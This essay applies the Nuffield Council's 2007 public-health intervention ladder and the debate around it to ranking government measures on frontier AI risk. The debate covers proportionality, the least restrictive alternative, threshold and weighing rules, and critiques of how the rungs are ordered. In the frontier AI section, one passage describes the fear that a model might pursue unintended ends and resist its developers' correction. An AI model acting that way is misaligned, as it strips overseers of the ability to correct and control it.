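# The Nuffield Council's intervention ladder as a way to rank options for reducing AI risk

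## The Nuffield Council's ladder of 2007

The intervention ladder ranks eight kinds of public-health measure from the least to the most intrusive. On the lowest rung, a government does nothing or simply monitors a problem, and on the highest it removes choice altogether, for example by isolating people who have an infectious disease. The higher the rung, the stronger the justification a government needs. The ladder first appeared in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007), a report on when and how a state should act to protect the health of its population. According to *Public health ten years on*, a retrospective on the Council's website, the ladder and the ideas around it have since informed policy at the UK Department of Health and the World Health Organization.

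Governments that want to lower the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar range of options. They can pay for safety research, require developers to disclose their findings, license the largest models, cap the computing power used to build them, or order a halt. Governments could easily rank these measures by intrusiveness, as the Council ranked health measures, but the ranking might not identify the least risky option that still works. The ladder ranks measures by how much they limit the choices of people and firms, and both mild and severe measures may leave a great deal of danger in place.

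### The Council and its working party

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is a British advisory body that examines ethical questions arising from biology and medicine. Its funders in 2007 were the Medical Research Council, the Nuffield Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. Its terms of reference were to identify such questions, publish reports on them and make representations where it judged that appropriate.

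The Council held a workshop on public health in July 2004 and set up a working party in January 2006 under Lord Krebs, then Principal of Jesus College, Oxford. The eleven members included a philosopher, two professors of law, a health economist, doctors and public-health researchers. They met nine times over 18 months, received 112 responses to a public consultation, and questioned interested parties, including a scientist from British American Tobacco and campaigners for and against fluoride in drinking water. Ten outside experts reviewed a draft.

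Krebs (2008), in *The importance of public-health ethics*, gave the reasons for the exercise. Many of the big killers in rich countries, such as heart disease and cancer, are linked to how people live, and any government that tries to change how people live hears complaints about the "nanny state". Yet these "lifestyle choices" are often not very free, because industry, government, income and genes all constrain them. Traditional bioethics had grown up around the doctor and the patient, where individual consent is central, and it had less to offer on measures that slightly restrict many people for a large common benefit. Krebs also observed that people stop objecting to some measures over time, and that few now object to pasteurised milk. His foreword to the report describes the harm linked to the earlier objections. In the 1930s about 2,000 people a year in Britain died of bovine tuberculosis,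 mostly from raw milk, but Parliament decided that the risk did not warrant a law, and no pasteurisation bill came before it until 1949.

### Mill's harm principle and the stewardship model

The working party started from John Stuart Mill's essay *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may compel an adult, by legal penalty or the pressure of opinion, only to prevent harm to others. People may reason or plead with an adult for his own good, but they may not force him. Applied to health, the principle can support isolating someone with a dangerous infection, but it rules out forcing an adult to diet. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics added that harm to others is usually necessary to justify coercion but not always sufficient, because intervening may be too expensive or too socially damaging.

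Mill allowed the state more than readers tend to remember. He exempted children, and others who need looking after, from the principle. He accepted joint undertakings for the common interest, which on the Council's reading include clean water supplies and limits on working hours. He also favoured the state advising and instructing people so that they could decide for themselves. The working party built an initial framework out of these elements and then judged it too individualistic. A strict demand for consent would block measures that put nobody at serious risk, because no authority can ask every resident about each one. The framework also did not address inequality in health. Finally, advice often fails. British information campaigns urged people to wear seat-belts, but use became nearly universal only when the law required it.

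The stewardship model is the working party's revision. On this view a liberal state must provide the conditions in which people can lead healthy lives, and must do so without needless coercion. The Council spells this out as goals and constraints. The state should:

- reduce the risks of ill health that people impose on each other;
- secure healthy surroundings, such as clean air and water, safe food and decent housing;
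- pay special attention to children and other vulnerable people;
- help people to overcome addictions and other unhealthy habits, beyond giving them advice;
- make healthy living easy, for instance through safe places to exercise;
- give people appropriate access to medical services;
- reduce unfair inequalities in health.

Three constraints weigh against these. The first flatly prohibits the state from attempting to coerce adults to lead healthy lives. The other two require only that it minimise measures that have neither individual consent nor an adequate democratic mandate, and that it try to minimise measures that people see as unduly intrusive and in conflict with important personal values.

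The Council declined to rank the goals and constraints, and it expected them to conflict. When they did, it advised choosing the policy that achieves the social goal while keeping significant limits on freedom to a minimum. This advice is of little use unless one can tell which policies limit freedom more, and the ladder provides a way to do so.

Some critics complained that the Council had not made clear what stewardship adds to Mill's position, and that it was confused about paternalism, meaning interference with people against their will for their own good. Two members of the working party and a member of the Council's staff (Baldwin, Brownsword and Schmidt) replied in *Stewardship, Paternalism and public health*. The Council's original answer was that stewardship, unlike paternalism, requires a mandate and the least intrusive way to reach a goal. The strength of that answer depends a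 good deal on the ladder, because someone has to be able to say what "least intrusive" means.

### The eight rungs

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics sets out the rungs in the following order, here with the least intrusive at the top.

| Rung | Kind of measure | The Council's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do nothing, or simply monitor the situation | No example beyond monitoring itself |
| 2 | Provide information | Campaigns to encourage walking, or eating five portions of fruit and vegetables a day |
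| 3 | Enable choice | A National Health Service "stop smoking" programme; cycle lanes; free fruit in schools |
| 4 | Guide choices by changing the default | A restaurant serves a healthier side dish as standard, with chips available as an option |
| 5 | Guide choices through incentives | Tax breaks on bicycles that people use to travel to work |
| 6 | Guide choices through disincentives | Taxes on cigarettes; charges for driving in inner cities, or fewer parking spaces there |
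| 7 | Restrict choice | Removing unhealthy ingredients from foods, or unhealthy foods from shops or restaurants |
| 8 | Eliminate choice | Compulsory isolation of patients with infectious diseases |

Rungs 2 and 3 add to what a person knows or can do. Changing the default leaves every option open and changes only what people get if they don't choose. Incentives and disincentives change the price or convenience of an option. The state takes options away by law only on the top two rungs.

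Most of the examples concern an individual deciding what to eat or how to get to work, but the Council's description of the most intrusive measures also covers laws that restrict "specific industries". In the food example on rung 7, a rule against an ingredient binds the manufacturer, and the shopper only finds a different product on the shelf. Intrusiveness therefore has to mean how far a measure limits the choices of people or firms, and the ladder puts both on the same scale. This will matter for AI because many of the proposed measures would bind a small number of companies first.

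Taxes on cigarettes are hard to reconcile with Mill's views, on which the ladder draws. As the Nuffield Council on Bioethics noted in its retrospective, Mill thought that taxing stimulants solely to discourage their use was as impermissible as banning them. But because a government has to tax something, he approved of its choosing goods that are harmful in excess. The Council also acknowledged that the ladder may need more rungs, and more argument about where each belongs.

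### The rule, and the three tests of proportionality

The rule is in paragraph 3.37 of the report, where the Nuffield Council on Bioethics adds that the public will probably accept a more intrusive policy only if it clearly works and its benefit can be weighed against the freedom people lose. Krebs described the requirement as stronger justification and "sound evidence". So a government that moves up the ladder needs an aim that is worth the loss of freedom and better evidence that the measure works.

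The working party's treatment of vaccination shows the rule in use. It compared voluntary schemes, schemes with incentives, and "quasi-mandatory" schemes that penalise people who refuse without an exemption. It thought quasi-mandatory schemes were easier to justify for a highly contagious and serious disease resembling smallpox, or when a serious disease was close to being eradicated. For routine childhood vaccination in the UK, it found only limited and complex evidence on whether more directive schemes would work better than voluntary ones, so it concluded that moving beyond the voluntary system was not sufficiently justified.

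What counts as justification comes mostly from an earlier paragraph, 3.18, on proportionality. The Council took this idea from a European Commission document of 2000 on the precautionary principle and divided it into three tests:

- **Balancing.** Is the public-health goal important enough to permit considering a particular law, policy or intervention at all?
- **Suitability.** To what degree will the measure achieve the goal?
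- **Necessity.** If more than one measure would achieve the goal, which of them intrudes least on the lives of the individuals or communities concerned "while still achieving adequate effectiveness"?

The necessity test most resembles a procedure for choosing between measures, and it is where the ladder applies. A measure must first be effective enough, and those that pass are then compared by how intrusive they are. The Council does not say how effective is enough, so the test can be read in different ways. The wording also varies slightly, since paragraph 3.18 refers only to the least intrusion, while the summary at the front of the report refers to the least intrusive and costly means.

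Compulsory seat-belts illustrate the three tests. According to figures the Council collected, an estimated 2,500 car occupants died on British roads each year around 1979 and 155,000 were injured, so the aim was clearly important. The transport secretary of the day said that compulsion could save up to 1,000 lives a year, which suggests that it was suitable. It also seemed necessary, because information campaigns, a less intrusive measure, had not been effective enough. However, the Council records in a footnote an argument that compulsory belts increased the number of cyclists and pedestrians involved in accidents. If that is right, the law moved some of the danger from people inside cars to people outside them, and anyone applying the suitability test would need to count both groups to notice.

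### The limits the Council set on its own tool

The Council attached three cautions to the ladder in paragraph 3.38. The ladder's main function is to compare policies by their intrusiveness and likely acceptability, and it does not support absolute judgements. A measure on rung 6 is more intrusive than one on rung 3, but its rung does not determine whether it is right or wrong. The Council describes the ladder as a tool for bringing the issues into sharper focus, not a formula, and at the end of the report it likewise declines to rank its ethical principles in a fixed hierarchy.

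Doing nothing, the bottom rung, is itself a value judgement and needs a justification like any other policy, because some people may suffer for it. The Council's example is a state that sets no speed limits or blood-alcohol limits for drivers, and so may allow deaths and injuries that it could have prevented. A footnote adds that doing nothing may require strong justification, for example when sexually transmitted infections are rising. If so, the simple rule that higher rungs need stronger justification is incomplete, because the strength of the case a government must make depends on the size of the threat as well as on the intrusiveness of the response.

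The Council's comparison of ways to provide fluoride did not settle which was best. It placed toothpaste and mouth rinses lowest on the ladder, fluoridated salt higher, and fluoridated water above both. Some research suggested that salt could be as effective as water if enough of the supply contained fluoride, at similar or lower cost, and shoppers could still buy salt without it. The necessity test would therefore seem to favour salt, but the people most likely to have bad teeth might be among those who did not buy it, and the evidence on benefits and harms was weak for all the options. The working party recommended that local and regional communities decide by democratic procedures, taking the alternatives into account.

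Another difficulty with the ladder comes from an example that the Council gave some pages earlier in the report and did not connect to it. An Australian school programme called "Bike ed" taught children to cycle safely. Education is among the least intrusive kinds of policy, yet the programme raised the risk of injury overall and doubled it among boys, probably because the children or their parents became more confident and the children then took more risks. The Council concluded that governments should monitor even gentle measures. The example is also a problem for anyone hoping to use the ladder to find the least risky option, because a measure near the bottom left the children in more danger than no measure at all.

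### Frontier AI and its computing power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike systems that do a single job, such as reading X-rays, one of these models can write software, answer questions in science and law, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. This year's frontier model is ordinary a year or two later. Few organisations can afford to build one. In the United States the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter a copy.

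People fear that someone might use such a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack the computer systems that run power grids and hospitals. They also fear that a model might pursue ends its developers did not intend and resist their attempts to correct it. In the worst cases, humans would permanently lose control. Experts disagree widely about how likely these catastrophes are. The working party wanted policy to rest on a statistical view of risk, which combines the probability of an event with its severity. For smoking or road accidents, there are deaths to count. There is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, so any estimate of what a measure achieves depends heavily on judgement.

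Regulators are interested in training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, because it is one of the few things about a future model that they can measure in advance. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw as much power as a town, which makes them hard to hide. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print their finest features. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", and so places extra duties on its developer, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But compute is only a proxy for danger. Better methods let developers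 reach the same ability with less compute, and a model can gain ability from extra computation while it is in use, so a fixed threshold tends to go out of date.

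## How the ladder is used to choose an option

A government needs more than a ranking by intrusiveness to choose a measure. Requiring stronger justification for higher rungs does not settle the choice, because an information campaign and a tax may both be sufficiently justified, even though the tax needs a stronger justification. If the government always preferred the lower rung, it would always do nothing, because that is the lowest rung. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, describes a similar view, on which a measure is worse the more options it closes off. He expects its supporters to prefer public-awareness campaigns to a tax on junk food, even if the campaigns do less to reduce obesity. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to add a rule that connects intrusiveness to results.

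Writers on public-health ethics usually discuss such rules as the "least restrictive alternative", the principle that one should choose the measure that restricts freedom least among those that achieve the aim. *Snakes and Ladders* (Dawson, 2016) traces the idea to American mental health law and identifies two quite different procedures that the phrase can refer to. The Nuffield Council's text suggests two more.

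### Four rules for choosing

The American health lawyer Lawrence Gostin gave one version in a 2005 chapter on preparing for pandemic influenza. As Dawson quotes him, officials need not settle for a less than optimal measure, but should take the least intrusive one that can "best achieve the identified health objective". A government following this best-outcome rule first finds which of the available measures would improve health the most. If there is more than one, it chooses the least intrusive, so intrusiveness only breaks ties.

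Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, examine a similar condition in an influential framework by the ethicist James Childress and colleagues. In the framework's example, if incentives would get tuberculosis patients to complete their treatment as reliably as detention would, the authorities should offer incentives. Allen and Selgelid point out that this preference for incentives holds only when all else is equal, including how well the two measures work. If detention worked better, the condition would not determine which to prefer, whereas Gostin's wording favours detention.

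The Canadian physician Ross Upshur proposed in 2002 that authorities should turn to more coercive methods only when less coercive ones "have failed". *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework* (2016), which the Canadian public-health centre NCCHPP produced for practitioners, also quotes his order of preference: education, facilitation and discussion come before prohibition, regulation or imprisonment. A government following this rule starts with the mildest measure, waits for results, and moves to a more coercive one if they are poor.

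Whether a government must try a milder measure first depends on what counts as failure. If evidence from another country is enough, the government can skip a measure that has already failed there. Drawing on Upshur's principle, NCCHPP asks whether a less restrictive measure could achieve the same ends, and a government can often answer that without trying the measure itself. Upshur also excluded health promotion from his framework, so applying it to campaigns about drinking goes beyond its intended use.

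The threshold rule relies on prediction. It requires an effectiveness threshold, the level of risk reduction a measure must reach to count as working. Write *T* for the threshold, *E*(*m*) for the expected effect of a measure *m*, and *I*(*m*) for its intrusiveness. The rule is then:

> Choose the measure *m* that minimises *I*(*m*), subject to *E*(*m*) ≥ *T*.

To apply the threshold rule, a government sets *T*, estimates the effect of each measure, discards those that fall short, and chooses the measure on the lowest rung among the rest. If it sets *T* as high as the most effective measure can reach, the rule gives the same result as the best-outcome rule. One attraction of the threshold rule is that it needs only a ranking by intrusiveness, which the ladder provides, and not an estimate of how much more intrusive one rung is than another.

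Under a weighing rule, the government compares the benefits of each measure with all its drawbacks, including loss of freedom, expense and unfairness. Dawson favours an approach like this, and suggests that policy makers think of a sound engineer's mixing desk, where each lever stands for a different value and moving one may mean adjusting the others. Weighing requires more information than the ladder contains. The ladder places restricting choice above a disincentive, but someone must still decide how large the extra restriction is before weighing it against a gain in health.

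### The alcohol example

The rules can lead to different policies from the same facts. Dawson imagines a government worried about rising alcohol use. It could inform the public, raise the price of alcohol, or restrict its sale by limiting opening hours and outlets. He gives no figures, so the numbers in the table below are invented. The table shows reductions in annual alcohol-related harm, and the government has decided in advance to seek a reduction of at least 5%. The last three columns matter only for weighing, and they express every drawback in the same unit as the benefit, percentage points of harm avoided.

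| Measure | Rung | Reduction in harm | Cost in lost freedom | Cost in unfairness | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information campaign | 2 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher price | 6 | 6% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Restricted sale | 7 | 8% | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Under the best-outcome rule, the government restricts sales because no other option achieves 8%. It does so even though the higher price would achieve three-quarters as much and intrude less.

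Under the step-by-step rule, the government begins with information. Suppose it allows two years for the campaign to show results, finds none, and then raises the price. It stops there because the 6% reduction exceeds its 5% target. Without a target, it could not tell whether a 6% reduction was a success or another failure. Any deaths during the two-year wait cannot be undone. With only three options the delay is fairly short, but a government that spent two years on each rung of the full ladder would take ten years to reach a price rise on rung 6. Dawson objects to this slow climb from one failed policy to the next, when good evidence may already show that information makes no difference.

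A government using the threshold rule relies on that evidence and raises the price immediately. However, its choice depends on where the threshold is set. If the threshold were 7%, the government would have to restrict sales. No single measure would meet a threshold of 9%, so the government would have to lower its target or combine measures.

It is often sensible to combine measures. Allen and Selgelid argue that requiring the least infringing measure makes sense when a government wants one measure for one goal, but that in other cases it could rule out a set of measures that would do more good together than any one of them alone. They also discuss David Resnik's argument that bans on trans fats might be unnecessary because education and compulsory labelling together might work equally well. It therefore seems best to list packages of measures as separate options and estimate each package's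 overall effect. A package has no obvious place on the ladder, though it must be at least as intrusive as its most intrusive part.

The choice depends on which harms the government counts and how much weight it gives them. If it subtracts only lost freedom from each option's benefit, the higher price comes out ahead, with a net benefit of 5 against 4 for restricted sale. But Dawson observes that a price rise is likely to be regressive, taking a larger share of income from poorer people. If the government also subtracts 2 for that unfairness, the net benefit of the higher price falls to 3 and restricted sale comes out ahead. With these figures, the choice changes once the government subtracts more than 1 for unfairness. Dawson thinks restricting sale might be both more effective and more just.

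Fairness can change the choice even when two measures work equally well. Allen and Selgelid imagine a 20% tax on large sugary drinks that applies only in the poorest areas, and a national ban on the same drinks that would prevent just as much obesity. They think it plausible that the ban is less objectionable, even though bans usually seem harsher than taxes, because this tax would place a disproportionate burden on the worst-off.

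### Two objections to the least restrictive alternative

Dawson has two objections to the principle as Gostin states it. First, officials who must use the mildest means to a given end can justify a harsher measure by choosing a more ambitious end, and it is unclear what would stop them. Second, if everyone agrees on the end, the principle looks trivial, because nobody would want to restrict people more than the end requires.

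A government can partly address the worry about shifting ends by publishing a threshold before it compares measures. Suppose a minister wants to restrict alcohol sales mainly because residents near bars have complained about noise. If the published threshold is a 5% reduction in harm, she cannot present the restriction as the mildest measure that works. She would have to argue openly for a threshold of 7%, or admit that noise is the real concern. For this to work, the government must also specify which harms it is counting, in which people, and over what period, because someone who cannot change the figure may still be able to change what it measures. For instance, a price rise that reduces total harm by 6% might do much less for the heaviest drinkers, so a minister could make it fail by redefining the aim around them.

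Publishing the threshold early does not stop a government from choosing one that gives the result it wants, though. Governments often know roughly how well the familiar measures work. One that wanted to restrict sales could announce 7% from the start, and one that wanted to leave the drinks industry alone could choose a figure so low that doing nothing would pass. The government should therefore justify the level by how serious the harm is and how much of it people should have to tolerate. Some later changes should be allowed, since a higher threshold might be reasonable if researchers discovered that alcohol caused twice as much cancer as they had thought. The reason for a change should be one that a person could accept without already favouring a particular measure.

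The charge that the best-outcome rule is trivial is fairly strong, since nobody gives up any health benefit by following it. But the rule may sometimes restrain officials who would otherwise go further than they need to. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics noted that politicians feel pressure to be seen to be "doing something", and a ban is usually more visible than a well-run clinic.

The charge is wrong about the threshold rule, which can require a real sacrifice. In the alcohol example, a government that goes no further than the higher price forgoes another two percentage points of harm reduction so that people can keep buying alcohol when and where they like. Many people would think that a bad trade-off. The rule ignores any benefit beyond the threshold and rejects any measure that falls just short, so with a threshold of 5%, a measure that achieves 4.9% is rejected however mild it is.

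A sharp threshold is hard to apply when the estimates are uncertain. If the threshold is a 5% reduction in harm and the estimates for the price rise range from 3% to 9%, the price rise passes on the central estimate of 6% but fails if the government wants to be nearly sure of reaching 5%. A usable threshold therefore specifies both the size of the effect and how confident the government must be of achieving it.

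Dawson also doubts, more broadly, that anyone can sensibly judge liberty in isolation, because expanding or limiting it nearly always affects other values. A threshold does not answer this complaint, since the rule favours the higher price however hard it falls on poor households. A government could add a second condition, such as excluding any measure that costs the poorest households more than a set share of their income, and might then have to restrict sales instead. Alternatively, it could rank measures by everything morally objectionable about them, including unfairness and loss of privacy, which is how Allen and Selgelid understand the condition in the Childress framework. But the resulting order might differ from the ladder's, and producing it would involve much of the weighing that the threshold rule was supposed to avoid.

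### The rule in the 2007 report

The necessity test fits the threshold rule best, since the Nuffield Council on Bioethics asked only that a measure be adequately effective, and a measure can be adequate without being the best available. But in the box that sets out the rungs, the Council says policy makers should weigh the benefits to individuals and society against the erosion of freedom, and also take economic costs and benefits into account.

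Dawson argues that the Council must choose between using the ladder as a policy tool and claiming to care about values other than liberty, because the ladder is no use if liberty is only one value among several. A more charitable reading is that the Council had two stages in mind. A government first weighs the problem against the likely drawbacks of acting, and decides whether to act and how much it wants to achieve. It then chooses the least intrusive measure that would achieve this. Dawson considers a similar reading and replies that it gives the ladder only a marginal role, since the important decisions come earlier. He is probably right about the role, but the ladder can still be coherent as a tool for the last stage of a decision.

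The Council's advice on alcohol is hard to reconcile with the step-by-step rule. The government's 2004 strategy for England had concentrated on education and communication, a review of advertising, enforcement of the ban on sales to under-18s, and voluntary measures by the industry. By contrast, *Alcohol: No Ordinary Commodity* (2003), a study sponsored by the World Health Organization, had stressed the effectiveness of higher taxes and of limits on the hours, days and places of sale. It found little evidence that teaching schoolchildren about alcohol worked, and some evidence that public-service messages and warning labels did not work. The Council recommended that the government adopt the measures the study found effective, including coercive ones on price, marketing and availability. It did not ask ministers to wait until the education campaigns had failed in England. It also recommended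 these measures together, though they belong on different rungs.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics came closer to a step-by-step approach on food labelling. The Food Standards Agency, the UK's food regulator, had commissioned a study of how well different front-of-pack labels worked. The Council wanted food companies to adopt the most effective scheme voluntarily once other experts had reviewed the findings. If the companies refused, the Council thought it would be appropriate for the government to legislate. The milder method came first, but the government would be waiting to see whether the companies cooperated, since the study would already have shown which label worked best.

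The Nuffield Council on Bioethics set no threshold, but it gave some guidance on how a government should make such decisions. It thought the procedures must be open and allow the public to take part, but it did not think a government could simply follow a public vote, especially when the scientific evidence is complex. Setting a threshold for alcohol would therefore require good estimates of the harm and an openly argued political decision about how much harm to accept.

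## What makes one rung higher than another

A government that uses the threshold rule may choose the wrong measure if two rungs are in the wrong order. Dawson examined the rungs one at a time and concluded that they rest on a vague sense that some policies are more "restrictive" than others, rather than on a clear measure of intrusiveness. Other critics have asked whether the ladder ranks policies by the right quantity and whether it leaves out some of the most useful ones.

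### Doing nothing, giving advice and building a cycle lane

The bottom rung of the original ladder covers two different policies, doing nothing and monitoring. Monitoring an infectious disease requires staff to collect reports and watch for outbreaks, which doing nothing does not. Dawson therefore suggests adding a rung, or treating inaction as the ground on which the ladder stands. Monitoring can also intrude on people, for instance when doctors must pass on patients' details without asking them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has since separated the two policies. *Responding to public health threats*, its short guide for decision-makers published in May 2022, puts "do nothing" at the bottom and "monitor actively" one rung up.

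Rungs 2 and 3 are hard to keep apart, because telling people about an option is often part of enabling them to choose it. It is also unclear why enabling choice should rank higher. One of the Council's examples of enabling choice is a cycle lane, and Dawson objects that a new lane restricts nobody. It costs money that the government could have spent on something else, but it gives people another way to travel.

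A defender of the ladder could reply that the cycle lane may take road space from drivers, and that building it involves the state more than printing a leaflet does. The Council did describe the ladder as running from individual freedom towards state intervention. But the state can do more without restricting freedom more. A national library service involves far more state activity than a small fine, yet only the fine penalises anyone. It seems better for the defender to concede the point and add that the order of these two options matters little, since neither needs much justification beyond its cost.

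### Taxes, subsidies and defaults

The middle of the ladder matters more. There the Council ranks a changed default below an incentive and an incentive below a disincentive. Dawson cannot see why taxing tobacco should be more problematic than paying smokers to quit. If the problem is pushing people in a particular direction, both policies do that. He doubts that an ordinary tobacco tax interferes with liberty at all, because smokers can still buy cigarettes and just have less to spend on other things. He makes an exception for a tax so high that an average person could not afford the product.

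The Council's order has some merit. Suppose a government either taxes smokers £10 a week or offers them £10 a week to stop. Both policies add £10 a week to the financial gain from quitting, but a smoker who carries on loses £10 a week under the tax and nothing under the offer. The difference matters most to people with little money because, as Byskov points out, heavy financial pressure can amount to removing the option for them.

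This defence has limits. Taxpayers who never smoked have to fund the payments, so the subsidy also involves some compulsion, though of different people. The rungs also classify measures by kind, not by strength. A tax of one penny a packet is on a higher rung than a payment so large that a poor person could hardly refuse it, yet the payment probably influences behaviour more.

The 2022 ladder from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics has no rungs for incentives or disincentives. Financial help for infected people who cannot afford to stay at home comes under making safer behaviour easier, and the Council treats the proper use of incentives as a further question that arises once a government has chosen its measures. The meaning of "default" also changed. In 2007 the default was the side dish a customer got without asking, whereas in 2022 it was a social norm, such as wearing a mask, which the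 government promotes through persuasive messages. These changes suggest that the categories are fairly loose. *Nudging by design* (2026) similarly notes that nudges, which steer people without forbidding anything, often cut across the ladder's categories in practice.

Someone can accept all this and still find the ladder useful. Paetkau (2023), in *Mandating Covid-19 Vaccination for Healthcare Workers*, agrees with Dawson that the rungs are hard to separate. He is unsure whether making vaccination a condition of employment belongs on rung 7 or rung 8, but he thinks it clearly intrudes a good deal and needs a strong justification either way. His argument is persuasive when the measures are far apart, because dismissing a nurse obviously intrudes more than sending her a leaflet. It is less helpful when they are close together. In the alcohol example, the government had to choose between raising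 the price (rung 6) and restricting sale (rung 7), so the order of those two rungs could decide which it chose.

### Liberty and the Council's other values

Dawson argues that the Council must give up either the ladder or its claim to care about several values, a dilemma that would remain even if the ladder were perfectly ordered. He sees a tension in the 2007 report, which makes liberty the value that determines policy when it describes progressive steps away from individual freedom, but elsewhere treats liberty as one of many considerations to be weighed. He thinks the ladder is useful only to a libertarian, for whom nothing but liberty matters.

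That seems too strong, because people can use a ranking by one quantity while caring about others. A buyer who wants a garden can still use a list of houses sorted by price. Byskov's more formal reply is to give the principle of the least restrictive means an "all else equal" clause like the one in the Childress framework, covering fairness and well-being as well as effectiveness.

The clause makes the Council's position consistent but also makes the ladder less important, because Dawson is probably right that all else is seldom equal. Real policies that differ in how much they restrict people usually also differ in effectiveness, cost or fairness. In most decisions, then, the ladder describes one drawback of each measure, and the government has to decide how much that drawback matters.

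The Nuffield Council's later guidance is close to this. In 2022 it listed intrusiveness as one of four factors, alongside the nature and degree of the harm, the certainty of the evidence, and the views of the people affected. It expects the most effective policy to combine measures from several rungs. Dawson also worries that, in practice, a ladder of liberty draws officials' attention to liberty and makes them less likely to give other values due weight. Whether that happens depends on how officials behave, so showing that the Council's position is consistent does not answer this worry.

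### Measures that add to autonomy

A deeper fault of the 2007 ladder is that it treats every measure other than doing nothing, even building a cycle lane, as reducing people's freedom. Griffiths and West (2015), in *A balanced intervention ladder*, argue that this reflects an extreme view of autonomy as "negative liberty", the absence of interference. On richer accounts, autonomy also includes being able to form one's own aims and act on them, which a government can help people do. Griffiths and West propose a two-sided ladder on which a measure can increase or reduce autonomy.

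They also claim that even Mill's version of negative liberty puts some measures on the positive side. Part of their reasoning, which Byskov cites, is that Mill thought social institutions should promote liberty in the sense of reflective self-determination. If a government warns someone that a medicine is dangerous, she can better understand the consequences when deciding whether to take it, and the government hasn't forced her to do anything.

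In 2017, Haynes and colleagues applied both ladders to 158 documents containing policy recommendations on diet and physical activity in Australia. *A scoping review of studies applying the Nuffield's 'intervention ladder' framework* (Ramamoorthy, Muhajarine and Gauvin, 2025) describes how Haynes's team classified the measures.

| Kind of measure | Rung on the 2007 ladder | Effect on autonomy, as Haynes and colleagues coded it |
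|---|---|---|
| Provide information | 2 | Increases it |
| Enable choice | 3 | Enhances it |
| Change the default | 4 | Neutral |
| Incentives and disincentives | 5 and 6 | Reduce it |
| Restrict or eliminate choice | 7 and 8 | Diminish it |

The coding puts incentives and disincentives together, as Dawson would presumably want. It also removes the 2007 ladder's built-in bias toward inaction. A government that cared only about autonomy would do nothing under the original ladder, but would have a reason to run stop-smoking clinics under the two-sided version.

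A defender could answer that the Council never denied these gains, since under its stewardship model the state should help people lead healthy lives. The government could count any gain in autonomy among a measure's benefits and use the ladder only for losses. This works as long as it doesn't count the gain twice. But information campaigns, clinics and cycle lanes would then all cause almost no loss of autonomy, so the lowest three rungs would merge into one.

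The two-sided ladder has its own problem, because one measure can have opposite effects on different people, and a single position on either ladder would not show who gains and who loses. A ban on smoking in restaurants takes an option from smokers and lets people with asthma eat out in comfort. Byskov's example is subsidised vaccination, which as an incentive puts some pressure on everyone but also gives a new choice to people who could not previously afford the vaccine.

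### Counting options and valuing them

A government that looks only at what measures take away still has to decide how to compare the losses. Byskov distinguishes two interpretations. On the quantitative one, the least restrictive measure is the one that removes or discourages the fewest options. On the qualitative one, it matters whether a measure removes freedoms that people have good reason to value. He thinks the ladder fits the quantitative interpretation best. Its middle rungs put increasing pressure on a choice, and its top two rungs directly reduce the number of options.

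His example is a man carrying an infectious disease. One measure bars him from work, and another bars him from work and from visiting his friends. Both allow him to be with his family. On the quantitative interpretation, the first measure is less restrictive because it leaves him two kinds of company, friends and family, instead of one.

Counting options gives the right answer in this easy case, where the second measure removes everything the first does and more. If one measure instead barred him only from work and the other only from seeing his friends, each would remove one option and the count would be tied. Yet the work ban may be far worse for a man with no savings, and the ban on seeing friends far worse for a man who lives alone. It is also unclear what counts as one option. Seeing friends could be one option or twenty, depending on whether the government counts the activity or each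 person he might visit.

Byskov thinks the number of options people have matters but is not enough to measure their freedom, and uses the economist Amartya Sen's work to explain why. Sen found it odd to say that someone choosing among three dreadful alternatives is as free as someone choosing among three excellent ones. Byskov's interpretation therefore relies on what Sen called capabilities, the real opportunities people have to do or be something. Isolation would restrict a disabled woman who depends on relatives for care more than it would restrict someone who can look after herself, unless the authorities arranged other care.

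The qualitative interpretation is hard to apply because someone has to decide which freedoms are valuable. Byskov suggests either a universal list, limited to basics such as healthcare, nutrition and adequate housing, or a list that depends on the circumstances. He also says this interpretation might allow a ban on sugary drinks in public institutions, on the assumption that buying them is not a valuable choice in itself. A follower of Mill would object to that assumption. Mill thought people were the best judges of their own interests, and an official who dislikes sugary drinks may too easily conclude that people lose nothing by going without them. Counting has the advantage of avoiding this kind of judgement, but the government could also reduce the danger by asking the people affected what they would miss.

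Byskov leaves open whether the ladder can still be used under his interpretation. If it can, a rung gives only a first estimate of how intrusive a policy is, and a government would then adjust that estimate for what people actually lose. One night of compulsory isolation might then rank as less intrusive than a permanent ban on seeing one's children.

### Measures aimed at systems

These arguments all concern measures already on the ladder. In a later paper, *Ladders and stairs* (2024), Paetkau contends that the ladder overemphasises personal responsibility and obscures systemic causes of ill health, so governments overlook policies that might work. Six of the eight rungs have "choice" in their names. His thesis had already listed some policies that fit badly under such headings. Stricter emissions standards reduce asthma and heart disease without anyone deciding to live more healthily. Better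 insulation and ventilation in new homes also prevent illness, but tenants cannot choose them unless such homes are built.

Paetkau's main example is vaccination against COVID-19 among healthcare workers. In one study across several Canadian centres, 20% of eligible workers refused an early offer of the vaccine in December 2020, and governments across the country later made vaccination a condition of employment. If the problem is defined as low uptake, the options are all ways of influencing the workers, from leaflets to dismissal. Defining it as patients and staff catching the virus adds other options, including better hospital ventilation, larger stocks of protective equipment and enough space to avoid overcrowding. Paetkau wants governments to compare these with the mandate, though he does not claim that they are always the best options and accepts that there may be no time for some of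 them once a pandemic has begun.

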